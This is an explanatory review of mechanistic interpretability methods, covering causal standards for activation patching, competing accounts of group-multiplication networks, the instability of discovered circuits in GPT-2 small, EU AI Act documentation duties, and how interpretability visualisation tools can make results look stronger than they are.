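Steering gives evidence of an average effect. If adding a vector to the activations reliably makes a model more polite, the vector controls politeness. It could also change other things, and a different vector might work equally well. Before saying that the model represents politeness along this vector, Joshi and colleagues would want to see that it works on other kinds of text, affects little else, and combines as expected with the rest of the computation. An engineer who only wants polite answers may not need any of this. Joshi and colleagues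 reply that success on a test set doesn't guarantee success in other settings unless the test can rule out explanations that would fail in those settings.

The counterfactual claim is the hardest to define. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-step procedure: work out from the actual run what determined its outcome, change one thing, and predict the new outcome with everything else held fixed. They argue that activation patching performs only the second step. Their standard seems too strict for a claim about the activation itself, since rerunning the prompt with that activation replaced gives an exact answer.

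The warning matters more when the claim is about a concept. "If layer 5 had held its activation from the Colosseum prompt, the model would have answered Rome" describes a specific rerun. "If the model had taken the tower for the Colosseum, it would have answered Rome" also assumes that the new activation changed only the landmark. Joshi and colleagues give inconsistent guidance on this point. Their checklist places activation patching on the middle rung and interchange interventions on the top one, but elsewhere they put interchange interventions on the middle rung too. Makelov and colleagues note that the two terms refer to the same method.

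### An audit of 10 papers, or 30

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a measurement to support a causal conclusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three for activation patching. The parts researchers target must account for all the routes to the behaviour, the patch must not activate a dormant route, and the metric must capture the behaviour. The dispute over patching along a direction is largely about whether the patch activates a dormant route.

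Lin and Liu checked whether papers state such assumptions. Accounts of their audit put its size at 10 or 30 papers, and both figures are correct because the main audit was later extended.

| | Main audit | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 10 | 30 |
| Coders | 1 | 2 |
| Material | Abstracts and searches of the main text | Titles, abstracts and publication details |
| Papers with a dedicated section on assumptions | 0 | 0 |
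| Papers that offer a validation score in place of assumptions | 5, and 3 more in part | 19 or 26, depending on how disagreements are settled |

The last row counts papers that present a result such as high faithfulness as evidence for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true for that claim to follow.

The extension's result of 0 out of 30 is almost no evidence about whether the papers have a section on assumptions, because such a section would be in the body of a paper and the coders saw only the abstract. The main audit did search the body, but Lin and Liu chose its ten papers deliberately. Even in a random sample, finding none in ten would be compatible with about a quarter of all papers having such a section. Six of the ten discussed some assumptions without giving them their own section. None of the ten included what the coder counted as a test that could prove the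 causal claim wrong.

The coders had difficulty making these judgements consistently. In the extension, their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also makes at least one factual error, describing the indirect-object circuit as 10 attention heads instead of 26. Lin and Liu say the audit can't estimate how common the problem is, and that their argument for disclosure doesn't depend on the counts.

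The extension does suggest a difference between methods. Under the stricter rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders gave a validation score in place of assumptions, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu think published work on illusions and other failures has made researchers who use patching more careful, though seven abstracts are too few to show it.

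## When two analysts explain the same model differently

Two research groups studied the same kind of small neural network and published conflicting accounts of how it works, each supported by interventions. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the setup and concluded that they do something else. A third group later found that both accounts were partly right. Researchers can check every possible input to networks this small, so a lack of data can't explain the disagreement.

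### A network that combines permutations

The networks learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a fixed number of objects. Rearranging 1 2 3 4 into 3 2 1 4 and then reversing the order gives 4 1 2 3. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group, which roughly means that combining any two gives a third and that each can be undone. Each network takes two of these permutations as input and must output the result of combining them, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

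The network has one hidden layer with 128 neurons. Each neuron adds two numbers, one determined by each input permutation, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU). The last layer combines these outputs into a score for each of the 120 possible answers. To explain the network, an analyst therefore has to identify which numbers each neuron assigns to the permutations and show why the resulting scores favour the right answer.

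### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues based their account on group representations. A representation assigns each member of a group a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour can be a rotation by 30 degrees. Adding 5 and 9 hours means rotating by 150 and then 270 degrees, which ends at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. To score a possible answer, you undo its rotation and take the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of the resulting matrix, which is twice the cosine of the remaining angle. For 2 o'clock, no angle remains and the score is 2, the maximum. For 3 o'clock, 30 degrees remain and the score is 1.73.

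According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks look up a matrix for each permutation, multiply the two matrices in the hidden layer and score the answers by the trace. In their main network, two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the output scores. They could also recover the matrix of the combined permutation from the hidden layer. When they removed the component for this matrix in the more important representation, the network's error rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the components for the two separate inputs made no difference.

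### Matching places

Stander and colleagues noticed that the inputs to each neuron took only a few distinct values. One neuron in their examples can be read as checking whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves the object from place 5 to some place k, and the check succeeds if the second moves it from place k to place 1.

| Place k | Number if the first move is from 5 to k | Number if the next move is from k to 1 |
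|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If the first permutation moves the object to place 2 and the next moves place 2 to place 1, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0 and the neuron outputs zero. If the next permutation instead leaves place 1 alone, the sum is −2 + 4 = 2, and the neuron's output shows that the object did not reach place 1. But if the next permutation moves place 4 to place 1, the sum is −4, which ReLU turns into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect such cases. Twenty-five checks of this type, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

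All the permutations that move place 5 to place 2 form a coset, and the neuron gives every member of a coset the same number. Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks on permutations of five or six objects. More than 99.2 per cent of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most barely varied within them. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the information in negative sums, the average error fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix account doesn't predict this drop.

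### Why both accounts fitted, and what each missed

For the four-dimensional representation that the networks use most, the trace equals the number of places where a possible answer agrees with the right one, minus 1. An answer that agrees in all five places scores 4, and one that agrees in none scores −1. A network that only counted matching places would therefore produce the same scores as one that multiplied matrices. Stander and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. They found no sign of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except for a one-dimensional representation that records whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps.

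*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports structure that both groups had overlooked. The representation's matrices move five evenly spaced vectors among themselves, much as quarter turns move the corners of a square. Each number in a neuron is the position of one of these vectors along a fixed line, so it can take at most five values, as Stander and colleagues had seen. It also comes from the entries of a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had seen. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's numbers have this form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions.

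Chughtai and colleagues had left the multiplication step unexplained. The coset account did not explain why the network uses these numbers, when many other choices would also cancel for the right pairs and some would nearly cancel for wrong pairs too. The new account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. A minimal circuit for the common one needs 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs 10² = 100 because its smallest set contains ten vectors.

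To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that try to prove a minimum accuracy for a network in less time than running it on every input. Each program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network could depart from it. In an invented example, suppose the right answer leads by 10 logits in the idealised network. If the real network's lead can differ from that by at most 3 logits, the real network must also be right. If it can differ by 12, the program can't prove that the network is right, even if the network never makes a mistake.

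Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and used their own explanation to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. The bounds averaged 50.4 per cent, but they were near 100 per cent for roughly half the networks and zero for roughly half. Neither of the earlier explanations gave a useful bound. A bound of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the program may have used needlessly pessimistic assumptions. In 45 of the networks, however, inspection showed that the new explanation doesn't hold, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the 100.

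They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account can't be correct. The results went in the same direction as before, so the original results were weak evidence for that account.

Lan and colleagues use the dispute as their leading example in calling for auditing standards, and say that inconsistent methods made the two accounts incomparable. This seems only partly right, because Stander and colleagues used the same task and architecture and also found that the networks concentrate on particular representations. The two accounts differ on what this means, and agreeing on experimental settings would not have resolved that. Research has since turned to training, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses how networks come to organise the matrices within a representation.

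### Seven choices on one task

Analysts can also disagree because they use the same tool with different settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how often this would happen if analysts had to describe a circuit in a regulatory filing. It keeps the model fixed and changes only the analysis. "Multiplicity" more often refers to models that make the same predictions in different ways. *EvoXplain* (2025), for example, studies explanations that change when a model is retrained on the same data.

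The design comes from psychology, where it is called a multiverse analysis. Researchers analyse the data using every combination of processing choices they could reasonably defend. They can show the results in a specification curve, a chart that sorts the combinations by outcome and lists the choices below each one. Readers can then see whether a finding depends on a few unusual settings.

Mahale varied seven analysis choices for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small: the objective used to find the circuit, the ablation method, the source of the corrupted prompts, the metric for judging the circuit, the threshold it had to meet, the prompt variant and the random seed, which picks the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven objectives crashed because of a bug in the software library, leaving 15,840 combinations, or specifications. Mahale registered the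 analysis plan before running them.

Fixed code then turned each circuit into a statement for the people who oversee the system. At the main level of detail, the statement gave the dominant band of layers (early, middle or late) and a size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 specifications, so only the other 7,561 produced a claim.

### From nine claims to a flip rate

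The flip rate is the chance that two specifications picked at random give different claims. The calculation starts with the chance, for each of the nine claims that appeared, that both specifications give that claim. For a claim with a 41.1 per cent share, this is about 0.411 × 0.411, or 16.9 per cent.

| Claim | Specifications | Share | Chance that both give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 3,107 | 41.1% | 16.89% |
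| Late layers, sparse | 2,153 | 28.5% | 8.11% |
| Late layers, moderate | 657 | 8.7% | 0.76% |
| Late layers, distributed | 489 | 6.5% | 0.42% |
| Early layers, sparse | 477 | 6.3% | 0.40% |
| Middle layers, moderate | 283 | 3.7% | 0.14% |
| Middle layers, sparse | 269 | 3.6% | 0.13% |
| Middle layers, distributed | 90 | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| Early layers, moderate | 36 | 0.5% | 0.00% |

The last column adds up to 26.8 per cent, so the flip rate is 73.2 per cent. Mahale's formula also excludes pairing a specification with itself, which makes almost no difference here:

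flip rate = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all claims) / (N(N − 1))

Here n is the number of specifications that give a given claim, and N is the total number of specifications, 7,561. With nine claims, the flip rate is at most about 89 per cent, and only when all nine are equally common.

The two most common claims contradict each other if they describe the model. Only one band of layers can be dominant, and an auditor examining the behaviour would look at opposite ends of the network depending on which filing they received. But both claims could be correct if they describe circuits. A circuit with ten edges might contain only the last steps before the output, and a circuit with 10,000 might contain the same steps plus thousands of earlier connections. The mistake would then be writing "the behaviour depends mainly on early layers" when the evidence only supports "most of this very large circuit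 is in early layers".

### Why fixing the metric is not enough

A regulator might try to prevent such conflicts by prescribing one of the choices. Mahale tested this by comparing only pairs of specifications that shared a given choice.

| Choice held fixed | Options | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective for finding the circuit | 6 | 70.2% |
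| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Source of the corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

Fixing the metric helps most, but analysts who share a metric can still get circuits of very different sizes. The combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts accounts for 78.8 per cent of the variation in circuit size (measured on a logarithmic scale), and the metric for only 0.7 per cent. The table fixes one choice at a time, but a technical standard could fix several. If it fixed all seven, the flip rate would be zero, but that agreement would not show that the prescribed settings gave the right answer.

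### How much of the disagreement comes from size

Mahale acknowledges that circuit size distorts several of the study's headline figures. When the claims name only a band of layers and leave out the size class, the flip rate falls to 57.3 per cent. If the comparison is also limited to circuits with the same number of edges, 27.1 per cent of pairs still disagree.

That last figure averages large circuits with small ones. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges never disagreed with others of their size, but they are poor explanations, since 10,000 edges is almost a third of the network. Circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer are small enough to serve as explanations, but they often disagreed. Mahale's published counts give them a flip rate of about 45 per cent among circuits of equal size, and at least 34 per cent at every size.

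The overlap figures are less convincing. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of its edges, measured by the Jaccard index. But this index has a lower maximum when two circuits differ in size. The published sizes imply that about 47 per cent of all pairs could not have exceeded 4 per cent even if the smaller circuit had been entirely contained in the larger. We can therefore infer little from the low median about whether the circuits have a common core.

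Controlling for size also reverses the comparison with random circuits. Over the whole grid, claims from random circuits flipped 67.7 per cent of the time, less often than claims from discovered ones. This is because 1,000 random edges touch every attention head and feed-forward layer in the network, so all large random circuits produce the same claim. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the discovered ones flipped on 27.5 per cent of pairs and the random ones on 42.3 per cent. The discovered circuits' advantage comes from those with 200 edges or fewer. At 10 edges, for example, the rates were 45 per cent for discovered circuits and 73 per cent for random ones.

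### Other weaknesses, and what survives

About half the specifications in the grid were discarded, and the discard rate varied sharply by metric. Only 0.3 per cent of those using comprehensiveness (usually, how much the model loses when the circuit is removed) failed to produce a claim, compared with 77.9 per cent of those using sufficiency (how well the circuit does by itself). As a result, comprehensiveness supplied 52 per cent of the results instead of the intended quarter. Mahale registered the threshold rule in advance, disclosed the imbalance and did not correct it afterwards, which avoids one source of bias but leaves the 73.2 per cent figure weighted towards comprehensiveness.

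One possible defence of unstable circuits is that different sets of edges can carry out the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for a copying task. To test this, Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits were right on the same prompts. They agreed 60 per cent of the time, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both circuits in each pair were scored on the same prompts, this would mean that the circuits are not interchangeable. However, each seed draws its own prompts, and about four in five pairs have different seeds. Mahale does not make clear whether the circuits in those pairs were scored on different prompts. If they were, a kappa near zero would be expected whatever the circuits computed.

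The study has a single author and covers one model and one task. Its confidence interval for the flip rate, 72.5 to 73.8 per cent, describes uncertainty within this grid and does not extend to other models. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. The flip rate is also not the chance that two real analysts would disagree, since they would not pick settings at random and many would start from the same defaults.

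A narrower result still holds. On this task, analysts who use published settings and find small circuits of exactly the same size disagree about which part of the model matters most on roughly 45 per cent of pairs. Méloux and colleagues also found that circuits in GPT-2 small vary when several settings change at once, although their circuits drew on a limited pool of edges. Their result supports the general finding of instability but doesn't confirm Mahale's percentages.

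### Agreement as a condition for filing

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether a claim is stable enough to file. The analyst lists every defensible specification, runs them all and calculates the share that produce the most common claim. The evidence is "filable" at a tolerance of α if that share is at least 1 − α. A tolerance of 20 per cent therefore requires a share of at least 80 per cent, and the most common claim here had 41.1 per cent. The least detailed statement, which was meant for a person affected by a decision and had only two possible versions, also fell short, at 72.9 per cent.

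The rule is practical because a regulator needn't decide which settings are correct. But it measures agreement, which can be uninformative. Every circuit with 10,000 edges led to the same claim, so an analyst who defended only settings that produce such circuits would pass with 100 per cent agreement. The result also depends on the list of specifications, because adding many similar options gives their shared answer more weight. An auditor would have to check the list and the content of the claim as well as the score.

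Parekh, in *The Parliament in the Model*, also worries that published circuits may reflect the analyst's choices as much as the model, but responds by looking for a consensus circuit across many settings. Such a circuit could usefully summarise what the settings have in common. Separate evidence would still be needed to show that the shared part explains the behaviour, because all the settings could share the same bias.

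### What the EU AI Act asks providers to document

The law behind Mahale's question requires less than a circuit. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what the technical documentation of a high-risk AI system must contain. Point 2(b) covers the design specifications, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise. Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the human oversight measures, including the technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's outputs. Point 3 covers the system's monitoring, functioning and control, including its capabilities, limitations and expected accuracy.

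The annex doesn't mention circuits or require providers to explain which internal components produced an output. A provider could describe the general logic through the system's architecture, training objective and inputs. Mahale's study therefore tests evidence that providers might offer voluntarily. If they do, the instability matters because Article 11 requires the documentation to let authorities assess whether the system complies. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, providers must draw up the documentation before they put the system on the market or into service, and keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

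These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards and national systems for assessing compliance were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new Article 113 moves the date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

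## What visualisation tools show and leave out

Mahale chose every setting in that study and published the list. But someone who opens a finished attribution graph on a website depends on other people's settings and may never see them. Neuronpedia, an open-source website that hosts data from inside language models, makes many of its graphs with circuit-tracer, a free software library whose lead developers were Anthropic fellows. Together they offer most of the displays described so far, many of which involve choices that can make a result look stronger or more certain than it is.

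### Feature pages, graphs and steering

Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists 8.6 million neurons in 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models, all available with "no setup and no GPU". These figures give the size of the database but don't measure how much of a model's behaviour the features account for.

Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes the page that each feature has. The page shows the feature's label, statistics, the texts that activate the feature most, and the tokens whose logits it raises or lowers most. Some labels have a score out of 100, and clicking on the score shows how a language model calculated it. Users can vote on labels, write their own, download the data, and type in new text to see whether the feature activates. Typing in new text is especially useful because it lets a sceptical reader test a label in seconds.

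Feature pages also give the source of their examples. One Neuronpedia page names the dataset and the language model that wrote the label, and lists 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. The feature has an activation density of 0.046 per cent. If Neuronpedia measured this on the same tokens, the feature was active on about 1,450 of them, and a visitor might read twenty. Another page lists the autoencoder's context size as 1,024 tokens, but its examples also come from 128-token prompts. If that feature responds to something mentioned 500 tokens earlier, these examples can't show it. Both numbers are on the page, but a user has to notice them and work out what the difference means.

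The graph interface in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) has four panes. The first shows the whole pruned graph. Clicking on a node shows its strongest connections in the second pane, and its top examples and the tokens it promotes in the third. Users can pin, group and name the nodes they consider important, and the fourth pane shows the result as a small diagram.

Users can then steer the model by setting features to new values, and Neuronpedia lets them choose the strength, the random seed and the temperature (how much chance affects each word). Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2B by multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to 10 times their original values. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, with a probability of 30 per cent, while "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 per cent. A screenshot showing only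 the word "Sacramento" would omit the strength of the intervention and the 70 per cent probability of other words.

### Where the defaults and limits are

The main settings and warnings for these tools are spread over several documents. One is the README of PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, a copy of the library that another developer published.

| Default or limit | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Each graph covers one prompt | Library paper |
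| The graph explains at most 10 candidate next tokens, or fewer if they cover 95 per cent of the probability | Library paper and README |
| The graph includes at most 7,500 feature nodes | README |
| Pruning keeps 80 per cent of the influence of nodes, and 98 per cent of that of edges | README (the paper's example uses 95 per cent for edges) |
| Graphs often miss features that affect attention | Library paper |
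| Large error nodes can hide important mechanisms | Library paper |
| Automatic labels are often inaccurate | Neuronpedia blog |

The README lists the defaults but doesn't repeat the paper's warnings about attention and error nodes. A higher node-pruning threshold keeps more nodes, as Hanna and colleagues explain, but the README suggests the opposite by describing pruning as keeping nodes "with cumulative influence >= threshold".

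Some visualisation tools are published with warnings. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced displays for a small model trained on Python code, but wrote that the work had "not yet been fully validated" and advised caution. Existing Python datasets contained words the model had never seen, which made the top examples uninterpretable, so the team removed or replaced those words. This is a sensible way to find out what a feature does on familiar text, but the cleaner examples are weak evidence of how it behaves on ordinary code. The post also announces graphs for one model that include attention, so at least one of the limits in the table is starting to ease.

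### What a threshold removes

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes until their total influence reaches the threshold. Suppose a graph for the Dallas prompt has only five groups of features, with these invented shares:

| Group | Share of influence | Running total | Kept at 0.6 | Kept at 0.8 | Kept at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 40% | 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Say Austin | 25% | 65% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
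| Capital | 15% | 80% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shortcut from Dallas to Austin | 12% | 92% | No | No | Yes |
| State | 8% | 100% | No | No | Yes |

At the default of 0.8, the shortcut disappears, and a reader could conclude that the model relies only on the two-step route. Raising the setting to 0.95 would show both routes without any change to the model.

The published Dallas graph shows how easily such details get lost. Hanna and colleagues' link opens it with a threshold of 0.6, and their link for the Spanish example uses 0.7, but neither threshold is in the captions. The Dallas caption gives the prompt as "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", while the chart of the model's answers below it is headed "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in".

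It is also unclear which dictionary (set of features) was used. Hanna and colleagues report using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, or about 96,000 for each of the model's 26 layers. But all 22 feature nodes pinned in the linked graph are numbered below 16,000, which is extremely unlikely with a dictionary that size. The graph probably comes from an older set of transcoders with about 16,000 features per layer. None of this undermines the finding, which other groups have reproduced, but anyone trying to repeat the experiment exactly would have to guess which prompt and dictionary to use.

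### Two prompts, one heat map

Many tools highlight tokens according to how strongly they activate a feature. If a tool rescales the colours for each prompt so that the strongest token is always darkest, weak activations can look strong, as small effects can in heat maps of attention heads. For example, if a feature's activation peaks at 0.02 on prompt A and at 2.0 on prompt B, both peaks will have the same colour.

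| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, activation | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Prompt B, activation | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Colour after rescaling, A and B | 0% | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Colour of A on B's scale | 0% | 0.25% | 1% | 0.5% |

After rescaling, the two heat maps are identical, although the feature is a hundred times as active on prompt B as on prompt A. Someone who saw them side by side would probably conclude that the feature responds equally to both prompts. On a shared scale, the map for prompt A would look blank.

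Rescaling the colours for each prompt is useful for finding which token matters most, but a shared scale can make the colours very faint. If one text elsewhere in the dataset had an activation of 50, even prompt B's peak would get only 4 per cent of the full colour. A simple solution is to keep the rescaled colours and print the activation of the darkest token beside each prompt.

### Full lists, equal lines and short labels

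A list of the top ten tokens always has ten entries, even when nothing stands out. The first feature page above lists the ten tokens that the feature suppresses most. The top token has a value of −0.07 and the other nine are tied at −0.06. They include "trial", "codes" and fragments of words in several languages, with no obvious theme. On the second page, the promoted tokens are all forms of "dashboard" or "dash", with values from 1.12 to 2.17. The two features may belong to different models, so their values aren't directly comparable, but the pattern within each list is informative. Neuronpedia prints the values, but if someone copied only the words into a paper, the first list would look as meaningful as the second.

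The weighted edges in circuit-tracer's small diagrams can show which links are strong, but a strong link isn't necessarily a certain one. If a researcher has confirmed one link by intervening on the original model and nobody has tested another of the same weight, the two will look alike unless the researcher marks the difference, for instance by drawing untested links as dashed lines. For a circuit averaged over many prompts, a fainter line could mark an edge that appears in only 40 per cent of bootstrap redraws.

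Labels shorten the evidence the most. In *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), Neuronpedia's founder Johnny Lin introduces the method behind many of the labels that appear when a user hovers over a node. He acknowledges that automatic labelling often fails, and says he made the new labels shorter partly because long ones take up valuable space in crowded graphs. According to Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, the labelling model receives 24 tokens around each peak activation, the peak token itself and the ten tokens that the feature promotes most.

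The new method can clearly be better. It labelled one feature "say 8", whereas the old method's label, "citation numbers", left out the fact that the next token was always 8. Another of Lin's examples is harder to judge. The old method described feature 5943 in layer 21 as a mix of locations, political words and code. The new one labelled it "cities", based on the tokens the feature promotes, which were all cities. The Dallas graph contains what appears to be the same feature, which Hanna and colleagues put in a group called "capital cities / say a capital city".

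These labels may all be partly right, because the first seems to describe the text that activates the feature, while the others mainly describe the feature's effect on the output. But a user who sees only "cities" can't tell that the word refers to the output, or that the feature may be active on political text and code. Lin also warns that the new method may miss subtle patterns in longer texts, though he had not yet found an example.

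### Reading words off each layer

Other displays turn the activations inside a model directly into words. The oldest, the logit lens, takes the vector after each layer and applies the final matrix that normally converts only the last layer's vector into logits. It then prints the top-scoring word for each layer. With a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the display might contain the following (the numbers are invented):

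| Layer | Top word | Probability | Second word | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Paris | 3% | the | 2.9% |
| 16 | Paris | 35% | France | 20% |
| 24 | Paris | 92% | France | 2% |

At layer 8, "Paris" is barely more probable than "the", but a tool that prints only the top word shows "Paris" three times, so the model appears to have the answer by that layer. The method would also return a top word for a random vector, so a word in the display is not evidence that the layer represents it. Even a high probability shows only that the final matrix can decode the word from that vector, not that later layers use it.

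Neuronpedia's introduction describes its Jacobian Lens, a newer display of a model's internal concepts, as a way to see what a model "holds in mind" at each token, and the natural language autoencoder as a translator of activations into plain English. Simple wording is reasonable in one-line summaries for newcomers, but "holds in mind" suggests that the model is using the concept, not just that the tool can read it out. A fluent English sentence is also harder to qualify than a list of tokens, because each token can have a number beside it.

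### How data scientists read such charts

The effect of these choices depends on how people read the displays. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied two popular tools for models that predict from tables of data. InterpretML builds a model that makes each prediction by adding values from one curve per input, such as age, and it plots those curves. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs of an existing model.

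The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then planted six of these problems in a dataset of US census records and watched 11 other data scientists explore it with one of the tools. For example, they changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the people with high incomes, which produced a spike in the chart. Only 4 of the 11 questioned it. One participant wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

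Several users trusted the tools because they were public and popular. Many also failed to notice that different charts had different scales, so they misjudged how much each input contributed. Rescaled heat maps can lead to the same mistake.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. For 97 of them, the researchers rearranged the names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less confident in the explanations, no more likely to voice suspicions, and no less willing to deploy the model.

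Survey respondents, who all had access to a tutorial explaining the scores, also had to say what the axes meant. For charts explaining a single prediction, 5.6 per cent described the score axis accurately and another 16.4 per cent were partly right. For the other two kinds of chart, only 1.9 per cent were accurate. About half of the answers for each kind showed no understanding.

More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Kaur and colleagues call the link between experience and scepticism strong, but experience had correlations of only −0.17 and −0.27 with the study's two confidence ratings. People who used InterpretML read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, so the choice of tool mattered, though the tools also explained different models. The study did not include attribution graphs, and interpretability researchers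 probably understand their own charts better than these participants did. It does show that explaining a chart in a tutorial is not enough to make people understand it.

A more recent survey suggests that users still lack good ways to check explanations. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. More than half had chosen their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29 per cent cited rigorous research as a reason. Forty-four per cent did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24 per cent had not tested whether it matched the model. About three quarters found the explanations at least moderately helpful, but people can find an explanation helpful even if it is wrong. The sample is also small, so each respondent counts for about 3 percentage points.

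### How many papers test explanations on people

Developers could find such misreadings by testing their displays on users, but published tests seem to be uncommon. One study found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7 per cent) had validated their methods with people, though MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news article about the study gives the number as 126.

That figure is almost certainly too low. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation". Their search terms did not include "user study" or "participants". The study by Kaur and colleagues would not have matched, because its abstract describes a "contextual inquiry" and a "survey". Of the 237 papers that were relevant, 128 (54 per cent) had tested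 an explanation on people. The 0.7 per cent figure is correct only if none of the other 18,000 papers had done so.

Other reviews found higher rates. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five included tests with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues counted user studies in 11 per cent of 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences. That figure is also approximate, because a language model made the count and disagreed with a human check on 3 of 25 sampled answers. The true share is uncertain, but it is probably well above 1 per cent and still a minority.

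Some of the tests were also weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many recorded only whether participants considered something explainable, or compared the new explanation with an obviously bad one. A better test would have people predict something the display should help with, such as which of two prompts activates a feature more strongly.

### What the documentation should contain

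Kaur's results suggest that many people who look at an image will not see a warning in the manual. But adding every warning to the image would make it unreadable. Kaur and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which longer explanations overloaded readers and people given too much detail followed a model's mistakes more often. A reasonable compromise is to print a few facts on the image and keep the rest in a record that opens with one click.

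| Item | On the image | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| Model and dictionary | Short names | Exact versions, layers and number of features |
| Input | The full prompt | Its tokens, and any comparison prompts |
| Labels | A mark for automatic or human | Dataset, examples the labeller saw, method and score |
| Thresholds | The value, and how many nodes it hid | All settings, including defaults and any limit that the graph reached |
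| Colours | The value of the darkest colour | Raw activations and the scaling rule |
| Errors | The share of influence not explained by the features shown | Replacement and completeness scores |
| Known failures | Only those that affect this image | The full list, with examples |

The caption for a graph like the Dallas one could read, "Gemma-2-2B, 16k transcoders. One prompt. Threshold 0.6, 140 nodes hidden. Labels by hand. Features shown explain 57 per cent of the influence on the answer. Dashed links untested." (The node count and the percentage are invented.) This takes two or three lines of small type, which an experienced researcher could hide while working. Exported images should include the caption by default, because people who see them in a paper or on social media did not choose the settings.

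Some of this would be easy to add. According to Hanna and colleagues, a graph's web address already stores the pinned nodes and groups, and the addresses in their paper also include the threshold. Neuronpedia also offers each feature's data as a file. A screenshot loses all of this, so it should come with at least a link to the graph. The graph should have a fixed version so that later changes to labels or dictionaries don't alter what the link opens.

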